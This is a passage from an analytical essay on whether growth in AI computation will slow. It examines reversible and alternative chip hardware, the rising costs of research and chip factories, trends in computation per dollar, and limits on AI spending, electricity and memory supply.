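The drawback is speed. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This holds for energy per second, because each operation takes half as much energy and the chip does half as many in that time. Two chips at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the power. By the same rule, a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips, so it would save money only if chips were cheap compared with electricity. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) add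 that the extra circuitry is considerable and that noise limits how low a signal's energy can go.

In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. It combines reversible logic with an adiabatic power supply on the same chip, which Vaire's Michael Frank calls a first. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives separate results at 500 MHz, where a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the chip's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple array of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of two, which matches the halving of electricity use that Vaire was claiming in May 2025. Kahn (2025) noted at the time that nobody had independently verified that claim.

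Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on the chip was deliberately simple. The second chip is meant to compete on performance and size as well as energy. Vaire's theoretical maximum is a 4,000-fold energy saving. FirstPrinciples reports plans for a product in 2027 or 2028. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept, and in September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) said that more demonstrators would have to follow.

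A chip from the University of Edinburgh saved more energy than Ice River but ran at 1 MHz, one five-hundredth of Ice River's speed. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip, a network of 16 artificial neurons that recognises which way an arrow points in an 8-by-8-pixel image. In simulation, an equivalent conventional design used 2.1 to 6.8 times as much energy. The chip also recovers energy without being fully reversible.

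Superconducting circuits might recover more energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a design that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock tick to the next, though apparently only in simulation.

Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips, because so much of their energy goes into wires, which are already logically reversible. An adiabatic power supply partly addresses this objection, since it can recover charge from wires as well as gates. But the largest measured saving was less than three doublings of efficiency, on a very small and slow chip. Reversible computing removes the Landauer limit in theory, but it hasn't yet made any practical processor more efficient than the best ordinary ones.

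### Superconducting, analogue and optical hardware

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. At 4 kelvin the limit is about 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules to remove one joule of heat from such a cold chip, which cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need several hundred. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit at −269°C (about 4 kelvin) that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its claimed advantage over present chips is a millionfold before cooling. If cooling took 500 joules per joule of heat removed, the advantage would shrink to about 2,000-fold, and this figure covers only one bit of memory, without the wires and logic of a processor. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that used less energy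 than the Landauer limit for their temperature, but they apparently failed to scale.

Analogue hardware represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages instead of strings of bits. The Edinburgh chip does this, so its measured savings of 2.1 to 6.8 times apply to analogue as well as adiabatic hardware. A related approach uses random thermal noise in the calculation. Normal Computing first tested such a chip in August 2025, but the thousandfold gain mentioned by ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, is a target for later versions. The AI hardware company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claim gains of up to 10,000-fold for some AI computations, but IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that this figure is based on simulations.

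Optical computers multiply numbers by passing light through filters or lenses. In 2022 a group at Cornell University used one to recognise handwritten digits with about 90 percent accuracy. It needed less than one photon per multiplication, or about 2.5 × 10^-19 joules of light. This figure excludes the energy used by the light source, the detectors and the electronics that convert data into light and back, which use most of the energy in such a system.

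### The ultimate bounds

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any system can change, whatever it is made of. A system with energy E takes a time of at least h/(4E) to move from one state to a clearly different one, where h is Planck's constant, so it can perform at most 4E/h steps per second. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass (mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules) could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann had divided mc² by h to get a similar limit of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram.

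Both bounds are more than thirty orders of magnitude above present chips. A computer at Lloyd's limit would be a ball of plasma at about a billion degrees, and Markov asks how anyone could remove the heat. Such bounds seldom matter in practice because they leave out materials, wires, errors and cooling, which limit engineers much earlier.

Engineers can often get around limits that look tighter, as they did with Moore's early limits on line width. The usual lens formula implies that 193 nm light cannot print features smaller than about 69 nm, but manufacturers used it for chips down to the 14 nm generation, partly by distorting the printing masks to compensate for the blur.

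Markov found one fundamental limit that he considers reasonably tight. Processors take up space and signals can't travel faster than light, so additional processors are eventually too far away to help. A computation that takes T steps on one processor needs on the order of T^(1/3) steps on a flat array of any size, and T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. A trillion-step computation would need about 10,000 steps on a flat array and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Stacking chips could speed it up about tenfold at most, and only with an unlimited number of layers.

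According to Markov, Lloyd's bound would let Moore's law continue for another 150 years. The industry estimated at the time that it would end in 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons.

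## What each further gain in computation per dollar costs

A hardware trend can end for economic reasons well before it reaches physical limits. If the cost of developing each improvement and putting it into production rises faster than what customers will pay for better chips, manufacturers will stop improving them. The economic version of premise 3 is that this point is near.

### The research behind each doubling

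The best-known measurement of the research cost comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their method starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes its growth rate from Moore's law, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, and assumes that this rate held steady from 1971 to 2014. The paper gives the rate as 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which means the number of transistors rises by 41 percent each year. Because the paper holds growth constant, any rise in research effort counts as a fall in research productivity by the same factor.

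One measure of research effort is the combined research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold in 43 years, doubling about every ten years.

The size of the rise in research depends on whose research is counted. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues get an 8-fold rise if they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and a 26-fold rise with one of the broader counts. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the total in 1971.

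The measure leaves out universities, government laboratories and the factories that mass-produce the chips. Any early spending missing from the records would exaggerate the rise.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the result depends on how an idea is defined. If one idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold. If one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because a chip gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the similar point that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would hardly be expected to take as few people as the first doubling did. Both objections count against the claim that ideas are running out, but they don't change the cost of the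 next doubling, which is the cost that matters for a plateau.

Guzey and his co-authors also show how four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half. They start from the 8-fold figure and suppose that half of recent semiconductor research was for other products, such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise. They then suppose that the average researcher has become a quarter as productive, because the best people moved into software, and that ageing companies have become half as efficient. But a company still has to pay for less productive researchers and its own inefficiency, so these last two assumptions explain the higher cost but don't remove it. Guzey and his co-authors find it implausible that the required effort stayed constant.

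Even the 18-fold rise is gradual, because it is spread over 21 or 22 doublings, each of which takes about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If the industry froze its research effort and each doubling continued to make further research harder at the historical rate, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to 3.3 after ten years and 4.7 after twenty. Transistor counts would still rise about 80-fold in those twenty years, compared with a thousandfold at the old rate. The rising research effort each doubling requires therefore produces, by itself, a long slowdown, even if people continue to do all the research.

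### Factories and lithography machines

The cost of a chip factory has risen faster. Under a rule of thumb named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, it doubles every four years. By 2024, TSMC planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or over $20 billion each.

Much of this money goes on machines. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc that is later cut into chips. A leading machine cost about half a million dollars in the late 1970s, and the newest cost around $380 million, an average of one doubling every four to five years. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which air and glass absorb, so they work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines,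 and nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC.

Such a machine adds less to the cost of a wafer than its price suggests. If a machine costs $200 million, roughly the price of the previous type, and exposes 150 wafers an hour, running 70 percent of the time for five years, it will make 4.6 million exposures at about $43 each. A wafer that needs twenty exposures then costs $870 more to make, and it sells for perhaps $20,000. But a company with only a tenth as many wafers to expose would pay $8,700 per wafer. High fixed costs therefore favour companies with enough customers to keep their factories full.

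To see how this can stop a trend, suppose the cost of a factory doubles with each generation. If factories are to remain the same share of the industry's sales, sales have to double in the same time:

| Years per generation | Growth in sales needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% a year |
| 3 | 26% a year |
| 4 | 19% a year |

World chip sales grew much more slowly than factory costs, from about $200 billion in 2000 to about $630 billion in 2024, or just under 5 percent a year. If factory costs double every four years and sales keep growing at 5 percent a year, then after twenty years a factory costs 32 times as much while sales are only 2.7 times as high. An industry that could support 24 leading factories at the start could then support only two, and less than six years later only one.

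The real industry has followed a similar course. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s. After GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained. But companies could postpone the end in the example by spending a larger share of their sales on factories, as the surviving companies have done, or by using each generation for longer. Faster sales growth would also postpone it.

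AI has made spending on chips grow faster. According to Epoch AI data, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. It doubled about every eight months, so for now buyers of the most advanced chips can pay for factories whose cost doubles every two years. They can do so only while total investment in AI keeps growing.

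### The cost per transistor

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if it fits enough of them on each wafer. If a wafer costs 50 percent more and carries twice as many working transistors, each transistor costs a quarter less.

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated what a customer would pay a factory for a large chip with a fixed number of transistors:

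| Process | In production from | Price of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | about $2,430 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | about $450 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | about $230 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | about $240 |

Transistor prices halved about every three years until 2011, took seven years to halve again and then stopped falling. Asterisk dates the end of falling transistor costs to 2011, but on this estimate the decline only began to slow then. The 5 nm price was also for a new process, and prices tend to fall as manufacturers pay off their machines and learn to waste fewer chips.

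The prospects for the newest processes are worse, because TSMC's N2 increases transistor density by only about 15 percent. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, an N2 wafer must cost less than $23,000 to lower the cost per transistor. Press reports have put the price as high as $30,000, which would make each transistor about 30 percent more expensive. TSMC does not publish its prices, so the true change could be much smaller.

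For AI chips, however, manufacturing is a modest part of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of chips from four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Its sales data, which cover slightly different chips, indicate that buyers spent about $196 billion that year, so components made up roughly a quarter of the price. Memory is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI, so the processor made up less than half of component costs, or at most about a seventh of the price.

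Doubling the cost of making the processor would raise the price of an AI chip by about a seventh at most. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of components, buyers would get almost four times as much computation per dollar without any technical progress. They are unlikely to get all of that, because the margin over component costs also has to pay for research and software.

### How fast computation per dollar is rising

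The newest trend also comes from Epoch AI's sales data. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold by the amount buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, this measure grew by 49 percent a year (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

Computation per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then grew at a rate close to doubling each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. Three years with only one change of generation is a short period from which to infer a trend, and longer records show slower growth. *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, Rahman (2024) found a rate equivalent to doubling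 every 2.6 years.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring chips' speed on numbers of different lengths. The series published by Our World in Data uses speeds for 32-bit numbers, although AI training mostly uses shorter ones, which chips process faster. Epoch AI's new measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score either way.

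Multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits removes most, but not all, of the gain from shorter numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its speed triples when the length halves, so its 4-bit score is 1.5 times its 8-bit score. The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. If it is scored at 4 bits, computation per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter in the data to the last, or about 40 percent a year. If it is scored at 8 bits, the rise is 2.1-fold, or about 31 percent a year, which is close to the older trend.

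Computation per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch AI uses the price that the chip's first owner pays. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so they pay for manufacturing but not a margin like Nvidia's. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A company that rented a TPU from Google would also pay Google's margin.

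Rental prices also include electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and they move with supply and demand. If a shortage raises the rent of a chip from $2 to $3 an hour, computation per rental dollar falls by a third although the chip has not changed, and a glut has the opposite effect. Purchase prices are therefore a better guide to technical progress, while rental prices show what a research project has to pay.

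Finally, a chip needs a server, network connections and cooling. Another series from Epoch AI includes some of these costs by counting the price of a chip as an eighth of the price of an eight-chip server. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its share of everything else costs another $30,000. If a new chip does the same work for half the price, the total falls from $60,000 to $45,000, and computation per dollar rises by only a third. If the new chip costs the same but works twice as fast, computation per dollar doubles, provided the rest of the system can keep up. This is one reason buyers accept increasingly expensive chips.

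### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's specifications help distinguish gains due to more transistors from gains due to better use of them. The table gives speeds for 16-bit numbers, so it excludes any gain from using 8 or 4 bits.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Trillion FLOP/s | Trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 21 | 1.4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 125 | 5.9 |
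| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 |

The V100 added special circuits for multiplying matrices, which the P100 lacked, and delivered about four times as much speed per transistor. The next large gain in speed per transistor came with the H100, which had bigger matrix units and a higher clock speed. The B200 delivered slightly less speed per transistor than the H100, so its entire gain in 16-bit speed came from having 2.6 times as many transistors. Better manufacturing explains only part of that increase, because both chips use versions of the same 4 nm-class process and the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon.

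Over the whole period, speed rose about 106-fold, or 6.7 doublings. Growth in the number of transistors accounts for 3.8 of those doublings, and better use of each transistor accounts for the other 2.9. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers added two more doublings for work that can be done with 4-bit numbers. For such work, more than half of the doublings came from matrix circuits, shorter numbers and other changes in design.

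Other estimates of the split vary. Epoch AI puts the growth in raw operations per second at about 20 percent a year, before counting gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 36 percent a year for 16-bit numbers, before counting further gains from matrix units and special number formats.

### Whether AI hardware has nearly run out of gains

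Dettmers argues that GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 because the features that improved them can each be added only once. He says designers added support for 16-bit numbers, matrix units, stacked memory, and then support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and now have almost nothing left to add.

The table does not support a 2018 peak in computation per dollar. The V100 already had matrix units and 16-bit numbers, and the B200 is 18 times as fast with numbers of that length. The V100 cost about $10,000, while the prices behind Epoch AI's figures imply about $37,000 for a Blackwell chip. Computation per dollar therefore rose about fivefold in seven years, before adjusting for inflation and without using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. That is a doubling about every three years, which is slower than the headline trends.

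His forecast has more support. Epoch AI also thinks that number formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Density is growing slowly, and joining two pieces of silicon doubles the silicon a manufacturer has to pay for. If designers find no new feature comparable to the matrix unit, technical gains in computation per dollar should slow. Computation per dollar could still rise for a time if chip designers accepted lower margins.

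In FirstMark's podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers and Dan Fu of Together AI debated the forecast. Dettmers stressed diminishing returns and the overhead of moving data, while Fu stressed the unused capacity of existing chips. Together AI says that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. In most cases, better use of existing chips can supply only part of that. If a training run achieves 30 percent of a chip's peak speed, perfect software could make it at most 3.3 times faster. A tenfold gain would require a program that now runs below 10 percent of peak, or a new method that needs fewer operations.

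Running a finished model often leaves more capacity unused than training does, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that each unit of computation became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, which is evidence that measuring only peak speed can miss real progress. But better use of a chip, like matrix units, can provide only limited gains, since no program can use more than 100 percent of the chip's capacity. Fu's argument is therefore a reason to expect a later plateau rather than none.

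A commenter on Dettmers's post objected that it ignores analogue hardware such as memristors, which store a number as an electrical resistance and can multiply by it in place. This would avoid much of the data movement that Dettmers worries about. It would also be a new technology rather than another GPU feature. The analogue chips built so far are too small to show what the technology would cost at scale.

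Even if chips stopped improving, computation could keep getting cheaper for a while. AI companies now replace their chips quickly because better ones come out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Suppose a $37,000 chip uses 1,000 watts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip is used for four years, the chip and its electricity cost about $10,000 a year. If no better chip appeared and the owner could keep it running for eight years, they would cost about $5,300 a year. Computation per dollar would therefore nearly double after chips stopped improving.

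## How long spending, electricity and chip supply can keep growing

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year, much faster than computation per dollar. AI companies made up the difference by spending more and running their chips for longer. Premise 3 therefore has a second economic form, in which chips keep improving but buyers run out of money, electricity or chips to buy.

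### Where the growth in training computation came from

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI splits the growth into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 0.76 |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 0.61 |
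| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 0.50 |

Together, these factors give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 4.2-fold. The estimates differ because data on some factors is missing for some models. Faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the doublings.

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. It has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training computation would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Companies can compensate by adding chips faster, at a higher cost.

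The number of chips understates the role of money, because newer chips also cost more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 large AI computing systems. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of their hardware grew 1.9-fold a year. If companies had spent the same amount on each new leading system, performance would have grown only 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9). Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the doublings in performance.

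Growth in the industry's total computing capacity would slow more gradually than that, because companies keep their old chips. Suppose that every chip lasts five years and that the capacity added each year has been 2.5 times the previous year's, the rate Epoch AI finds since 2024. Suppose also that spending then stops rising, while computation per dollar keeps improving by 30 percent a year. Total capacity still grows by 77 percent in the first year, because the chips that wear out were bought when the industry was adding far less capacity. Growth falls to 45 percent in the third year and 30 percent in the fifth. By then capacity is seven times its initial level, whereas the old trend would have multiplied it almost a hundredfold. If chips also stopped improving, capacity would triple in four years and then stop growing.

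### Spending as a share of world output

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital expenditure for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) expects more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year from five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For the whole industry, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

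The five companies can no longer pay for such growth out of their earnings. Their capital expenditure has been rising by about 70 percent a year, and their cash from operations by about 23 percent. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that, on those trends, capital expenditure would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had nearly reached that point by the spring. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its cash from operations had risen by 30 percent.

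Companies can continue past this point by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, and Amazon has sold bonds. According to an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's expansion, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But growth then depends on what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can change much faster than power grids or chip factories can.

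World output sets a firmer limit. The table starts with spending at 1 percent of world output in 2026 and assumes output grows 5 percent a year, including inflation. The last column is close to the trend Pilz and his co-authors found for the cost of the leading systems.

| Year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 2030 | 7% | 13% |
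| 2032 | 18% | 48% |
| 2034 | 47% | 173% |

All investment, including houses and railways, makes up about a quarter of world output. AI spending would reach that level in about five years if it doubled every year, and in just under seven if it grew by 70 percent a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow well before the mid-2030s, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, in which case the same share of output would pay for more chips.

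An AI company can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the capacity in operation at the end of that year. If two companies started with 20 percent and both growth rates continued, their share would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. For the industry to quadruple its capacity every year, its spending would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

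### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI systems doubled about every year between 2019 and 2025. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts (MW), and they projected that the largest in June 2026 would need 600 MW. Growth has been faster than they projected. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest site, at about 946 MW, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

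Nine more doublings would take the record from 946 MW to 484 gigawatts (GW). The United States uses about 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 480 GW. If the record doubled every year, by September 2035 a single site would need as much electricity as the whole country uses now. If it doubled every ten months, it would reach that level in early 2034. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a site's total power is higher than that of its computing equipment. If the 946 MW covers only that equipment, cooling would bring either date forward by a few months.

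Nobody will build a 484 GW site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so a site that size would cost about $18 trillion, or roughly 15 percent of a year's world output. But computing capacity could grow enormously before the trend reached that point. The energy efficiency of the leading systems has risen 1.34-fold a year, which compounds to 14-fold over nine years. With 512 times as much electricity as well, the last site would have about 7,000 times the computing capacity of the first.

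The industry as a whole would run short of power sooner than its largest site would, because it already uses much more. All the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that demand doubled every year, it would match the United States' total electricity use by mid-2031.

Energy forecasters expect much slower growth than a doubling every year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Its main projection for 2030 is about 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3 percent. That is an average of 108 GW, and growth of about 15 percent a year. If the power needs of AI chips doubled every year from 10 GW, they would reach about 225 GW by the middle of 2030. Chips don't run at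 full power all the time, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Either the growth of AI slows sharply before 2030 or the agency's projection is far too low.

The nearest obstacle is the time needed to connect a site to the grid. According to Epoch AI, developers can turn empty land into a working AI data centre in under two years. The International Energy Agency says that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that strained grids put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk of delay. Pilz and colleagues thought a 2 GW system would probably be feasible in 2028. A 9 GW system in 2030 would need the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they expected it to face severe problems with permits and equipment, and possibly local opposition.

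Companies can get around this by generating electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, or by dividing a training run among several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Both options cost more than a single site with a good grid connection, but AI companies can afford expensive electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the upfront cost adds $7.6 billion a year. Even if electricity made up the whole operating cost, doubling its price would raise the annual total by only about 11 percent. A year's delay, however, could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle while they become outdated.

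Known construction plans show some sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to a list that Epoch AI published in June 2026, it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, stay there until October 2027 and rise to 3.7 million by January 2028, which is about one doubling every ten months. The slowdown could be smaller if Epoch AI has missed some plans, or larger if construction is delayed.

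Physics would allow far more electricity than this. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025 and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also says solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as much power for AI, or about 18 doublings. The first hundredfold would require taking up to 30 percent of the world's electricity from other users or building that much extra supply. The rest would require an enormous number of solar panels, which people could hardly build as fast as AI has grown recently. The speed of construction therefore matters much more for the coming decade than the physical limit.

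### Memory chips and packaging

In 2025, production of AI chips was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging rather than processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. HBM is the stacked memory next to the processor in an AI chip, and advanced packaging is the step that mounts the two on a shared base. The shortage therefore had little to do with how small a transistor can be.

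HBM has also become a larger part of the cost of AI chip components, rising from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. Components account for about a quarter of what buyers pay for an AI chip, so HBM accounts for about a sixth. If HBM doubled in price and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, the chip would cost about 17 percent more, which would cancel roughly half a year of progress in computation per dollar.

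Existing factories can't make much more memory and new ones take years to build, so in the short run a higher price only affects which buyers get it. Over time, higher prices pay for new factories, but memory makers may still hesitate to build them because a factory that opens after AI spending has stopped rising could lose a lot of money.

AI companies also worry about ordering too much capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather lose customers in the short term than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). The article also reports that companies were rationing computation in spring 2026. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free capacity and set daily limits for some subscribers, while Anthropic metered use during peak hours on weekdays. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since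 the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's article of May 2026.

Such a shortage is poor evidence of a plateau, because it appears whenever demand grows faster than supply, even if supply is growing rapidly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

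Chip supply also seems sufficient for the largest systems. If the trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would use about two million chips, which Pilz and colleagues estimate would be 1 to 27 percent of that year's production. The range is wide because they were unsure how many chips the industry was making and how fast production could grow.

### Forecasts of a slowdown and of continued growth

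One forecast of a slowdown has already failed. In 2023, Asterisk estimated that if memory speed became the main limit on training, the computation in the largest runs could grow no more than threefold by 2030. It allowed for growth of two to three orders of magnitude if better software relieved the memory problem. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 24 times as much. One weakness of the threefold estimate is that each new chip comes with its own memory, so buying more chips also increases the total speed at which they can read data.

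Recent forecasts of a slowdown are based more on financial limits. Epoch AI expects a slowdown once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, unless AI transforms the economy first. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could keep adding chips for years on a fixed budget. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

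Growth in the revenue that ultimately pays for the chips might also slow. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes the natural expectation that AI companies growing three- or fourfold a year will slow to doubling, then 50 percent, and eventually 20 or 30 percent as they approach the size of the world's largest firms. But Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, spending on computation was still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

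Slower growth in computation could also slow the improvement of software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, assumes that better algorithms come from research that needs computation. Growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete is then proportional to growth in computation. Under OpenAI's projections for its computing capacity, systems would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability about seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The model assumes that software alone can't drive an acceleration, so it isn't evidence against one.

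*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before it reaches limits on power, chips, data or the speed of communication between chips. The paper spreads this growth over a decade, which gives 2.5-fold growth a year, down from 4.5-fold when it was written. In its scenario without a software feedback loop, algorithmic progress also slows, so training efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling. Together, the two trends would still increase effective training computation ten-million-fold over the decade.

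If energy efficiency rose 1.34-fold a year, it would improve about 19-fold in ten years, and the 10,000-fold increase would still need about 535 times as much power. Scaling up from the 300 MW of Colossus in March 2025, one training system would need 160 GW, or a third of average US electricity use. But the largest systems owned by companies have had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If a future run used all of that spare capacity, 16 GW might be enough. That is still far more than any existing site has, but companies could plausibly build it across several locations within a decade.

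Both sides therefore expect training computation to grow more slowly than it has, but they disagree about how long it can keep growing around 2.5-fold a year. In the earlier example, total capacity grew sevenfold in five years of flat spending. If the capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold until the end of 2028 and spending then stops rising, the industry would still have about 45 times its 2026 capacity by the end of 2033, an increase of more than five doublings. If growth of 2.5-fold a year continued throughout, it would have about 600 times its 2026 capacity.

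## Whether automated chip research could outrun diminishing returns

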